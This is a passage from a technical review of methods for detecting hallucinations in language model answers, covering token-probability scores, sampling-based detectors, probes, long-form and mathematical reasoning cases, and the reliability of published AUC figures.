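Sampling a model repeatedly shows whether its answer changes between runs. When the answer is short, the first token may largely determine it, and a single run already computes the probabilities of the alternatives to that token. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) tested whether those probabilities alone are enough to detect hallucinations.

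Their score uses a single greedy answer. It skips spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", takes the 100 most probable tokens at the first position with content, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. If $H$ is the entropy of these rescaled probabilities and $K$ is 100, then

$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}$$

The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. It is 0.85 if two tokens share the probability equally and 0.70 if four do.

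Gabriel and Wang used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. The three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a larger model graded their answers. Semantic agreement, the main competing detector, is the share of ten sampled answers that mean the same as the greedy answer.

| AUC | First token | Semantic agreement | Stated confidence |
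|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.632 |
| PopQA, Mistral 7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.701 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.614 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral 7B | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.696 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.774 |
| Average | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.700 |

The first-token score's lead over semantic agreement is statistically significant in only three of the six rows, so it is safer to call the two methods equal on these tests. But the first-token score needs only about one eleventh as much generation. The two scores are also fairly strongly correlated (0.67 on average). Combining them raised the AUC by an average of just 0.021 over the first token alone, so the first token's probabilities already contained most of the information that the ten samples provided about these answers.

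Gabriel and Wang did not test any likelihood of the whole answer, so these results do not show how much the first token improves on the plain average over all tokens. Some improvement is likely, because easy later words dilute the average.

The first-token score depends on the first token distinguishing between possible answers, which it does not always do. The two answers about Sotorasib, KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D, differ only in their last letter. A model that splits its probability between them could still give a high probability to the first token, which the two names presumably share. If the model replies "The capital city of Australia is Canberra", the first token with content is "The", and its probability reflects the choice of wording. The score therefore suits systems that restrict replies to a name or a number.

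### Adding the most uncertain token

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, keep the average over the whole answer but combine it with the answer's most uncertain token. Their Calibrated Entropy Score, or CES, starts from the entropy at each position. Let $\bar{h}$ be the average of these entropies and $h_{\max}$ the highest. Then

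$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F_0(\bar{h}) \times F_0(h_{\max})}$$

$F_0(z)$ is the share of tokens in a reference set whose entropy is $z$ or less. The reference set can consist of answers that a judge has accepted as sound, or of all the model's answers. If an answer's average entropy is higher than that of 80% of the reference tokens, and its maximum is higher than that of 98%, its CES is the square root of 0.80 × 0.98, or 0.89.

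$F_0$ never decreases, so applying it to the average entropy alone would leave the ranking unchanged apart from ties. It puts the average and the maximum on the same scale so that they can be combined, and any new information comes from the maximum. Extra easy words lower the average but should not affect the maximum. However, the highest entropy may occur where the model was only choosing between synonyms.

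Villani and colleagues tested CES on eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, with up to 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations. Six of the models were open, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and the other four were GPT-4o-mini and three versions of GPT-4.1. The median AUC was 0.653 for CES and 0.652 for both perplexity and mean token entropy. CES had the highest AUC of seven single-answer detectors in 43 of the 80 combinations. Counting the tokens in the answer worked best in 11.

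A gain of 0.001 is too small to matter in practice, and it may not be real. The researchers built the reference set from the same answers they used to measure the AUC. They also compared 44 ways of summarising the token entropies on these experiments, and the formula above performed best. Either step could produce a gain this small.

There is also some doubt about the baseline, because perplexity and mean token entropy have identical AUCs, to three decimal places, on all eight benchmarks for both Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. Two different scores are very unlikely to match this closely, which suggests that both were computed from the token entropies. If so, the experiment compares CES with mean token entropy, and only indirectly with normalised likelihood.

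The accompanying theory offers only a weak guarantee for short answers. Villani and colleagues prove that the error rates of a test based on CES fall exponentially as the answer gets longer, assuming that token entropies are independent and tend to be higher in hallucinated text. They acknowledge that the test loses power when an answer has fewer than ten tokens, as most names and dates do. They also confirm that entropies from hallucinated and sound answers follow different distributions in 72 of the 80 combinations, but the difference is small. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions has a median of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

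On GPT-4o-mini, the AUC averaged over the eight benchmarks is 0.678 for CES and 0.674 for the plain average, but 0.578 for semantic entropy with ten samples and 0.624 for its discrete version. On Llama 3 8B, the corresponding figures are 0.665, 0.660, 0.637 and 0.655. A developer using these models would have gained nothing, on average, by paying for ten more answers to calculate semantic entropy.

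### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

The figures from these studies are hard to compare because each study used its own questions, models and marking. To avoid this problem, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on the same answers. They used 17 datasets and four main models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and repeated seven of the datasets with Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers, and the researchers excluded "I don't know" responses. Sampling-based detectors used five extra answers.

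Two of the datasets show where likelihood works and where it doesn't. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, while TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the average AUC over all five models. The self-judgement row refers to the lower-compute variant of P(True), which does not show the model any sampled answers.

| Detector | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
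|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of one answer | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Self-judgement, true or false | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA, a trained probe | 0.87 | 0.79 |

On TriviaQA, perplexity comes close to SelfCheckGPT without generating any more text. On TruthfulQA, every detector except the probe does badly. This is expected because TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, which a model can repeat with high confidence each time it answers and then rate as true when asked to check. The probe has an advantage because its training data included labelled answers to other TruthfulQA questions, from which it may have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

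Perplexity also had a higher average AUC than semantic entropy across eight question-answering datasets, by 0.05 to 0.13 for each of the four main models. Some of these datasets offer multiple-choice options or supply a passage, so the average doesn't measure factual recall alone. Some of the figures in the average are also very unreliable. On HotpotQA, the AUCs for Qwen3 8B are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that they were computed from only about 64 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, perhaps all sharing the same wrong answer.

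Li and colleagues tested a weaker version of semantic entropy than the one Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature*. They used half as many samples and grouped them with a small entailment model instead of GPT-3.5. This could explain some of the difference between 0.79 and 0.73. It is unlikely to explain all of the reversal, because semantic entropy also did worse than single-answer scores in Villani and colleagues' experiments, which used ten samples.

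The low AUCs in this benchmark may still be too high. Li and colleagues applied a common rule to decide which end of each detector's scale indicated a hallucination, and none of their AUCs is below 0.5. With so many weak detectors, a few should have fallen below 0.5 by chance. The rule may have reversed those detectors' scores, so that a true AUC of 0.45 appears as 0.55.

Self-judgement did better on the larger models, as Farquhar and colleagues had expected of P(True). On TriviaQA it had an AUC of 0.86 for both Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.78 and 0.79 for perplexity. It was slightly ahead of perplexity on one 8-billion-parameter model and slightly behind on the other. For a large model, it may therefore be worth making one extra call to ask whether the answer is correct, although this would not help much with misconceptions.

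The setup can matter as much as the choice of detector. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, perplexity has an AUC of 0.91 in this benchmark, while Gabriel and Wang reported 0.79 for the first-token score with the same model and dataset. The prompts, the selection of questions and the marking all differed, so the 0.12 gap can't be attributed to the detectors alone. Detector rankings can also change with the dataset or model.

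### What probes gain and what they need

Probes with access to the model's activations give the strongest results. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) tested a probe that learns how much weight to give each token's activations, adds up the weighted activations, and converts the sum into a probability of error. For each training question, they sampled ten answers and used the share that were wrong as the target instead of a single right-or-wrong label, so a question the model got wrong three times out of ten had a target of 0.3.

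They trained a separate probe for each of five models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on each of three sets of questions. The probes' AUC averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.68 to 0.88, while length-normalised entropy averaged 0.61 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.80 on the same tests. The probes still averaged 0.72 when they used only the activations from the question, before the model had written anything. A system could use such a probe to send a hard question to a search engine or a larger model without first generating an answer, which a likelihood score can't do.

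A detector that uses activations can still do worse than perplexity. CCS, one of the detectors in *OpenHalDet*, uses no labels and looks for a direction in the activations that classifies a statement and its opposite consistently. Its average AUC on the question-answering datasets was 0.57, compared with 0.70 for perplexity.

A probe's advantage may also shrink or disappear on new kinds of question. Kossen and colleagues trained probes on all but one of their datasets and tested them on the one left out. In these tests, probes trained on semantic entropy averaged 0.02 to 0.11 higher in AUC than probes trained on right-or-wrong labels, depending on the model and answer length. The two types did about equally well when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. On left-out datasets with short answers, neither type matched the methods that sample ten answers.

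One explanation is that the probes learn shortcuts from their training data. BioASQ, a set of life-science questions, includes many yes-or-no questions, which usually have low semantic entropy because few different answers are possible. Kossen and colleagues found that probes on Llama 2 7B predicted semantic entropy very well on BioASQ even from the model's early layers, and suspected that the probes were mainly recognising yes-or-no questions. A probe that relied on this shortcut would be of little use on a dataset without such questions. Likelihood needs no training, so it cannot fail in this way, although its threshold may still need adjusting.

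### Access and cost

Normalised likelihood, first-token confidence and CES all require token probabilities, which not all commercial interfaces return. Villani and colleagues obtained the 20 most probable tokens at each position for GPT-4o-mini and the GPT-4.1 models through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. According to O'Reilly and users on the developer forums, OpenAI and Google provide token probabilities only for some of their more recent models or settings, and Anthropic has never provided them.

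These reports do not cover the companies' newest models, and companies sometimes change what they allow. GPT-4's probabilities were unavailable when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments but available by the time they published. A developer should request log-probabilities from the exact model and settings the system will use before building anything that depends on them.

Normalised likelihood needs only the probability of each chosen token, so twenty alternatives are more than enough. For CES, they give an approximate entropy. Gabriel and Wang used 100 alternatives and did not test a smaller number, so first-token confidence might work less well through a commercial interface that returns fewer. If the interface returns no probabilities, the developer can still use SelfCheckGPT, discrete semantic entropy, self-judgement or stated confidence, which can all work from text alone.

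The detectors differ much more in extra computation than in AUC. Li and colleagues timed them on Llama 3.2 3B, using up to 100 examples from each of four datasets that included mathematics and code. On average, perplexity took 4.5 seconds per dataset and stated confidence took 11. Self-judgement took 174 seconds because the model wrote an explanation before its verdict. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy each took about 440 seconds, almost all of it spent generating the five extra answers. The exact times depend on hardware and answer length, but sampling extra answers will always multiply the computation needed for generation.

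The table below lists each detector's requirements and typical AUC. The figures from Li and colleagues are averages on TriviaQA for the same five models, so they can be compared with one another. The other figures come from different questions and marking methods.

| Method | Access needed | Extra computation | Typical AUC | Year and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity or normalised likelihood, one answer | Probability of each chosen token | Almost none | 0.81 | 2026, Llama and Qwen, 3B to 70B (Li and colleagues) |
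| First-token confidence | Top 100 probabilities at one position | Almost none | 0.82 | 2026, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, 7B to 8B (Gabriel and Wang) |
| Calibrated Entropy Score | Top 20 or more probabilities at every position | Almost none, plus a reference set | 0.65 | 2026, six open models and four from OpenAI (Villani and colleagues) |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | Text; probabilities optional | Ten more answers and a grouping model | 0.79 | 2024, Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, 7B to 70B (Farquhar and colleagues) |
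| Semantic entropy, five samples | Text and answer probabilities | Five more answers and a grouping model | 0.73 | 2026, Llama and Qwen, 3B to 70B (Li and colleagues) |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text | Five more answers and a contradiction model | 0.83 | 2026, Llama and Qwen, 3B to 70B (Li and colleagues) |
| P(True) with samples | Probability of the verdict token | Ten more answers and one more call | 0.70 | 2024, Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, 7B to 70B (Farquhar and colleagues) |
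| Self-judgement without samples | Text; probability of the verdict optional | One more call | 0.83 | 2026, Llama and Qwen, 3B to 70B (Li and colleagues) |
| Stated confidence | Text | One short call | 0.72 | 2026, Llama and Qwen, 3B to 70B (Li and colleagues) |
| Probe trained on similar questions | Internal activations | Training, then almost none | 0.76 | 2026, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, up to 9B (Miftakhova and Zaytsev) |
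| Retrieved evidence | Text and a search system | A search and a checking model | No comparable figure | – |

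## Does the score work on long answers and step-by-step reasoning?

Normalised likelihood is a poor detector for long answers. A biography usually mixes many true claims with some false ones, and a single average doesn't show which are false. In mathematics, longer solutions are more often wrong, so dividing by length removes most of the signal. Looking for the least likely passage or training a small network on the whole sequence of probabilities recovers some of the signal, but most of the evidence for these methods comes from short answers or from text that another model wrote.

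### One average for many claims

Suppose a model writes a biography of 100 tokens. It guesses the person's birthday, so the two tokens of the date have a joint probability of 1/365, and each of the other 98 tokens has a probability of 0.90. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.85, only slightly below the 0.90 of a biography with no guess. A true biography in slightly less predictable prose, with a probability of 0.84 per token, would score lower than the one with the guessed birthday.

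Even a perfect score for the whole text would be of limited use. In *Hallu Entity*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) divided 157 biographies by GPT-3.5 into entities, which are names, dates and other small units of meaning. The average biography had 120 entities, and 15% of all entities were hallucinated. Withholding such a biography would lose about 100 correct entities to avoid about 18 hallucinated ones, so it would be better to flag the hallucinated ones.

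Scoring single tokens takes no extra work, but a flag on part of a surname is of little use to a reader. To score entities, a system has to group the tokens that belong together and combine their scores, usually by averaging.

Scoring individual claims takes more work. "Lanny Flaherty is an American actor born on December 18, 1949, in Pensacola, Florida" contains four claims, about his nationality, profession, date of birth and place of birth. A language model usually separates the claims and rewrites each as its own sentence. The system then has to find the words in the original that express each claim, and one word can help express two claims, as "born" does here. These steps require further model calls, so the score no longer has the advantage of needing almost no extra computation.

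### Tests on long factual text

Choosing among whole texts by normalised likelihood can be worse than choosing at random. In *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5 3B wrote biographies and GPT-5-mini checked the facts in them. Overall, 52% of the facts were right, but only 45% were right in the half of the biographies with the highest average log-probability.

*Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested individual claims. The researchers prompted Llama 3 8B with 200 open-ended factual questions from LongFact, which covers 38 subjects. The model then split its answers into claims, wrote Google searches for each claim, and judged whether the results supported it. This gave 2,394 true claims and 223 false ones, and the researchers compared the false claims with 223 of the true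 ones.

Qin and colleagues scored each claim by the arithmetic and geometric means of its token probabilities, and by the average probability of its one, three or five least probable tokens, or of its least probable 5%, 10% or 15%. They did the same with token entropies, then repeated everything using only the tokens in entities. They report that none of these scores was reliably better than guessing at separating true claims from false ones.

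The result is a little less decisive than it sounds. The paper shows overlapping histograms but gives no AUCs, and with 223 claims of each kind it would be hard to tell an AUC of 0.55 from 0.5. The labels also came from an 8-billion-parameter model, and labelling errors make any detector look worse. But the labels must have been at least partly accurate, because other detectors did much better on claims labelled in the same way.

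Qin and colleagues explain the failure by saying that the probabilities reflect confidence in a claim's wording rather than its truth. This is plausible but probably incomplete. Names and dates leave less room for rewording than ordinary prose, so restricting the score to entities should have helped if wording were the only problem, but it didn't.

Yeh and colleagues found that token scores gave only a weak signal of which entities were hallucinated. They used 17 language models to score the tokens in biographies written by GPT-3.5. Plain likelihood and entropy flagged too many correct entities. The better methods were SAR, which weights tokens by their relevance, and Focus, which passes some of the uncertainty of earlier words on to later ones. The choice of method mattered more than the size or family of the scoring model.

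All the methods performed poorly when errors were sparse. In biographies where less than 10% of the entities were hallucinations, their F1 scores were around 0.2. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of hallucinations caught. A detector that caught half of the hallucinations but raised seven false alarms for every correct flag would score 0.2.

The position of the errors helps explain the difficulty. Only 9% of the first six words of a sentence were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six. Late words are also the easiest to predict from the rest of the sentence, so the score tends to be too high where most of the errors are. Proper nouns and numbers cause the opposite problem, because they often have low probabilities even though about two-thirds of them were right in these biographies.

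SAR produced fewer false alarms but missed more hallucinations. It measures a token's relevance by deleting it and checking how much the sentence's meaning changes. Deleting either "Santa" or "Cruz" from "Santa Cruz" changes the meaning little, so SAR gives both words a low weight, even though a reader would want to check the place name.

As in Bouke's tests, none of the scoring models had written the text, so GPT-3.5's own probabilities might have done better or worse.

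### Looking for the weakest passage

An obvious way to avoid dilution is to score a text by its least probable token. But one improbable token may just be a rare name or an unusual opening word. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, compromise by averaging the probabilities of every three consecutive tokens and taking the lowest average:

$$\text{LSC} = \min_j \; \frac{p_j + p_{j+1} + p_{j+2}}{3}$$

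In one of their examples, the model was asked to name the table-top mountains in the Guiana Highlands that inspired *The Lost World*. It replied "The table-top mountains of the Guiana Highlands of South America" without giving the name, tepuis. Most of this reply repeats the question, so its perplexity is low. But its three lowest-scoring tokens average only 0.40, low enough to flag the reply.

Qiao and colleagues tested the score on six Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They counted an answer as right if its words overlapped enough with the reference. The table shows AUCs averaged over the six models and includes, for comparison, EigenScore, which measures how much five sampled answers differ in meaning.

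| Questions | Perplexity | Lowest span | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| CoQA | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Scoring an answer by its least probable span beats perplexity on all four datasets, and matches or beats a method that needs five more answers. Most of the gain seems to come from taking a minimum rather than from the length of the span. On SQuAD with Llama 2 7B, the AUC was 0.46 for perplexity, 0.65 for the least probable single token, 0.69 for a three-token span and 0.61 for an eight-token span.

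These are all question-answering sets with mostly short answers, so they don't show that the method works on the long texts that motivate it. It may not, because the minimum tends to fall as a text gets longer and contains more spans. If each span in a true text had a 2% chance of falling below the threshold, independently of the others, a text with 20 spans would raise a false alarm 33% of the time, and a text with 300 spans almost always would. Scores based on the least probable tokens were also among those that failed on LongFact claims. If the method is useful for long texts, it is probably for scoring one sentence at a time.

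### Training a network on the sequence

*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) keeps the whole sequence of probabilities and trains a network to recognise patterns in it. At each position, the network receives the log-probabilities of the chosen token and 19 leading alternatives, plus five summary figures such as the entropy and the chosen token's rank. It processes the sequence in both directions, averages its output over the 15% of positions where its own activations are largest, and produces one probability that the text contains a hallucination. The network has 5 million parameters, far fewer than the model it monitors.

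The researchers trained it on about 60,000 labelled chat replies, summaries, data descriptions and answers. They tested it on these tasks and six others, including mathematics and code, using a single threshold for all of them. With probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B, it had a macro-F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.34 for perplexity. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for finding hallucinations and for finding sound text. A much larger classifier trained on the same examples, but using the words instead of the probabilities, reached 0.62.

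The gap between 0.67 and 0.34 exaggerates how much better the network ranks texts. Random guessing would score 0.51. Perplexity's 0.34 is about what giving every text the same label would score (0.33), which suggests that one threshold can't suit tasks with such different typical perplexities. The differences in AUC, which needs no threshold, are smaller. The network had 0.71 and perplexity 0.63 on RAGTruth, and they had 0.61 and 0.46 on FAVA, a set of knowledge-intensive answers.

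Even so, the order of the probabilities carries information that an average loses. The best classifier trained on summary statistics for the whole text reached a macro-F1 of 0.43, while a network given only the chosen token's log-probability at each position reached 0.59. Length doesn't explain the difference, since length alone had an AUC of 0.56 on the full test, compared with 0.72 for the network.

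Shapiro and colleagues mostly scored text that other models had written. When Llama 3.1 8B generated its own answers, the AUC ranged from 0.59 on XSum summaries to 0.90 on SQuAD. Each model needs its own detector. The macro-F1 of the one trained on Llama's probabilities fell from 0.67 to 0.54 when it was applied to Qwen's. The detector gives one verdict for the whole text, so it can't identify which claim in a biography is false.

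### Discounting uncertainty about wording

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, try to isolate the uncertainty that matters. When a model is about to write a word, it may be unsure what kind of fact to mention next, which synonym to use, or what the fact is. Only uncertainty about the fact suggests an error. Their claim-conditioned probability therefore takes the kind of fact as given and ignores the choice of synonym:

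$$\text{CCP} = \frac{P(\text{words with the same meaning})}{P(\text{words that give the same kind of fact})}$$

Suppose the text so far is "She was a". The model gives 0.30 to "doctor", 0.24 to "physician", 0.06 to "lawyer" and 0.40 to words that would begin a different kind of fact, such as "native" (of Ohio). It writes "doctor". The plain probability is 0.30, which makes the word look like a guess. The claim-conditioned probability counts "doctor" and "physician" together and leaves out the words that would begin a different kind of fact, so it is 0.54/0.60, or 0.90. If "physician" and "lawyer" swapped probabilities, the plain probability would still be 0.30, but the claim-conditioned one would fall to 0.60.

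Claim-conditioned probability aims to remove uncertainty about wording, which Qin and colleagues blame for their negative result. It requires the probabilities of the alternatives and some way to sort them by meaning, which usually means running a second model. In the tests on GPT-3.5's biographies, Yeh and colleagues found that it still tended to flag too much, especially in the biographies with the most errors. It also doesn't help detect a false claim to which the model gives a high probability.

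### Probes and direct questions

Detectors that don't rely on the answer's token probabilities have done better on long text. Qin and colleagues compared several on LongFact claims and on biographies, again using Llama 3 8B. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true claims accepted and the share of false claims rejected, so guessing gives 50%. The last column gives the results for detectors trained on LongFact and tested on biographies.

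| Method | LongFact | Biographies | Biographies, after training on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states a probability | 53.4% | 56.3% | – |
| SelfCheckGPT, 20 samples | 69.1% | 71.9% | – |
| Model answers true or false | 69.9% | 72.3% | – |
| Model reasons, then answers true or false | 74.9% | 74.8% | – |
| Probe on activations | 74.4% | 77.0% | 71.1% |
| Model fine-tuned to judge claims | 76.1% | 78.2% | 74.7% |

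The probe did better than asking the model only when its training and test claims came from the same source. After training on LongFact, it did slightly worse on biographies than the untrained true-or-false question. Letting the model reason before it gave a verdict worked about as well on biographies as the fine-tuned version, and required no labels. Adding explanations and related questions to the fine-tuning data raised the figures to 79.6% on LongFact and 80.9% on biographies.

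Probes are more attractive when computation is limited. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) report that probes perform comparably to methods that sample many answers, with as little as a hundredth of the computation. They tested the probes on open models with up to 405 billion parameters. The probes also worked on text from other models when a smaller open model supplied the activations, so a developer who uses a commercial model could run its text through an open model and probe the activations there.

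### False claims that follow from earlier ones

Once a model makes a false claim, it assigns higher probability to other claims that would follow from it. For example, if it invents a birthplace in Texas, it may go on to name a Texas high school. The school fits the text so far, so its tokens can have high probabilities even though it is also false. Because of this effect, which researchers call snowballing, only the first error in a chain may have a noticeably low likelihood.

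*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how unsupported claims cluster in long answers from Qwen3 models, using Claude to check each claim by web search. As the models grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the chance that a supported claim was followed by an unsupported one fell from 74% to 29%, but errors clustered more. In the 8-billion-parameter model, an unsupported claim was 1.7 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. The clustering remained when the analysis included only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which reduces the influence of topics that are difficult throughout. Some parts of a topic may still be harder than others, so the clustering doesn't prove that one error caused the next.

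The argument that a detector can't see these later errors starts from a comparison with a stronger model, which Chakrabarti calls an oracle. For each candidate token $x$, let

$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$$

where $p_M$ is the model's probability and $p_O$ is the oracle's. If tokens are drawn from the model, the average of $\delta^2$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\delta]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

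Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk". Suppose the model gives two names a probability of 0.5 each. The variance is zero if the oracle does the same, and 1.2 if the oracle gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The model's probabilities are identical in both cases, so a detector that uses only those probabilities cannot distinguish them.

At the first unsupported claim, the model's token entropy and its disagreement with the oracle rose together. The entropy then lost half of its rise within one token, while the disagreement took three to five. Semantic entropy showed a similar pattern across claims. In the four models with up to 8 billion parameters, it was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a run. These later claims outnumbered the first ones by nearly four to one (10,900 to 2,858).

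Chakrabarti's description of such detectors as blind to the later errors goes further than the evidence, which supports only the conclusion that a detector based on entropy gets a weaker signal from most of the errors in a run than from the first. The comparison covers only unsupported claims, so it gives no AUC, and a score that falls by a third can still be higher than it is for true claims. The formula doesn't prove blindness either, since a quantity that can't be computed from the model's probabilities may still be correlated with them. The paper did not test normalised likelihood, and it leaves a direct comparison of detectors for later work.

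A flag on one claim should probably lower confidence in the claims that depend on it, even if those claims score well. Focus does something like this by passing uncertainty forward, but Yeh and colleagues found that it could also penalise sound text that followed a doubtful word.

### Mathematics, where length is the signal

A solution to a mathematics problem is long, but it usually has a single right answer, so one score for the whole text makes more sense than it does for a biography. Whether that score is an average still matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues tested the score with and without averaging on GSM8K, MATH500 (a set of competition problems) and DeepScaleR (a harder collection). They also tested the number of tokens alone, treating shorter solutions as more likely to be correct. The table gives AUCs for two Llama models.

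| Problems | 1B, average log-probability | 1B, sum | 1B, length alone | 8B, average log-probability | 8B, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| MATH500 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

On the two harder datasets, the average token log-probability is barely better than guessing, and token count alone achieves most of the best result's improvement over guessing. The summed log-probability works well largely because it falls with every extra token.

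Summing two other scores, Self-Certainty and DeepConf, creates the opposite length bias, making long solutions look safer. Self-Certainty measures how far the model's distribution at each step is from giving every token an equal chance, and DeepConf uses the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Both assign more confidence to more sharply peaked distributions. On MATH500 with the 1-billion-parameter model, Self-Certainty had an AUC of 0.71 when averaged and 0.24 when summed. Reversing the summed score's ranking gives an AUC of 0.76, the same as for length alone.

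Most of TokUR's apparent advantage over length-normalised log-likelihood comes from not dividing by length. The method makes small random changes to the model's attention weights, averages the resulting predictions, and adds up the entropy over all the tokens of a solution. In the paper's main comparison, this sum has an AUC of 0.81 on MATH500 with the smaller model, against 0.55 for log-likelihood averaged over tokens. The plain sum of log-probabilities reaches 0.79 without any changes to the weights, and TokUR falls to 0.57 when divided by length.

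Longer solutions are probably wrong more often because harder problems take more steps. If so, the score partly measures how hard the question is. Zhang and colleagues sorted problems by how many times another model failed them in ten attempts, and found that TokUR's AUC tended to fall as the problems got harder. A score that reflects difficulty is still useful for deciding which problems to answer, but less useful for choosing among several solutions to the same problem. For that purpose, the researchers did divide by length.

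Length is also an unreliable guide outside mathematics, as its AUC of 0.56 on HALT's mixed tests suggests. But averaging can also be unreliable for reasoning. On logic puzzles about who lives in which house, the average log-probability from Qwen2.5 3B had an AUC of 0.42, so its wrong answers tended to score higher than its right ones.

The uncertainty of individual tokens may be more helpful for finding the faulty step than any total over the whole answer. One GSM8K problem asks for the difference between two delivery workers' earnings, $9,600 and $7,200. The 1-billion-parameter model wrote "7200 - 9600", and its uncertainty rose sharply at the reversal and again at the minus sign in the final answer. This is one of a few hand-picked examples, so it shows only that such spikes can happen.

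### A short answer after long reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning that came before. Call the question $q$, the reasoning $r$ and the answer $a$. The token probabilities of the answer give $P(a \mid q, r)$, but a user who wants to know how sure the model is would want

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r)$$

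which covers all the reasoning the model might have written. The two can be very different. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at a problem lead to 42 and 40% lead to 48, and each attempt ends with "so the total is" and the number it has just worked out. Whichever number the model gives, its probability at that point may be 0.99. The score shows that the answer follows from the reasoning and not that the reasoning is right. This is snowballing again, with the whole solution as the earlier text.

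Scoring only the final answer, as Lau and colleagues suggest, therefore avoids the problem of length but may lose most of the signal. A low probability would still show that the reasoning had left the model unsure of the answer, but a high one would be only weak evidence that the answer is correct. The usual way to estimate $P(a \mid q)$ is to have the model solve the problem several times and count how often each answer comes up, which multiplies a computation that may already be long.

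If the provider hides the reasoning, a developer can at best get probabilities for the visible answer, and so can't compute the sum over the whole solution. The number of hidden tokens may still be available, since providers often charge for them. Length predicted errors well in mathematics, so it would be worth testing whether this number does too. But that evidence comes from small models writing ordinary worked solutions. A model trained to reason at length may use extra tokens to check its work, in which case a longer solution could be more likely to be correct.

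## How far can the published AUC figures be trusted?

An AUC depends on who decided which answers were wrong. Changing the marking can move it by 0.2 or more, even if the model, its answers and the detector stay the same. The most trustworthy figures for normalised likelihood range from 0.56 to 0.79 and come from a 2026 study in which people marked answers to short factual questions. Some published figures are higher because of the marking, the questions or a very small sample.

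### Who marks the answers

Few researchers use people to judge whether the answers are correct. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Six used human labels. The other 61 used an automatic correctness labeller, and only 14 of those compared it with human judgement. The most common labellers were judge models (26 papers), overlap scores (19) and exact or near-exact matching (14).

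The best-known overlap score, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference answer. Precision is the length of that series divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The score is usually the harmonic mean of the two, and papers often count an answer as right if it scores at least 0.3 or 0.5.

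*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of word-overlap scoring misjudging answers. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a twelve-word sentence that named Jane Austen and gave the date 1813. The reference answer was just "1813". Precision is 1/12 and recall is 1, so the score is 0.15 and the answer counts as wrong. Another model said a television season had 23 episodes when the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so the score is 0.5 and the answer counts as right.

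A correct answer of $L$ words scores $2/(L+1)$ against a one-word reference, so a threshold of 0.3 marks every correct answer of six or more words as wrong.

### Random labelling errors

Labelling errors do the least harm when they have nothing to do with the detector's score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that such errors pull every detector's AUC towards 0.5. Their result simplifies to

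$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

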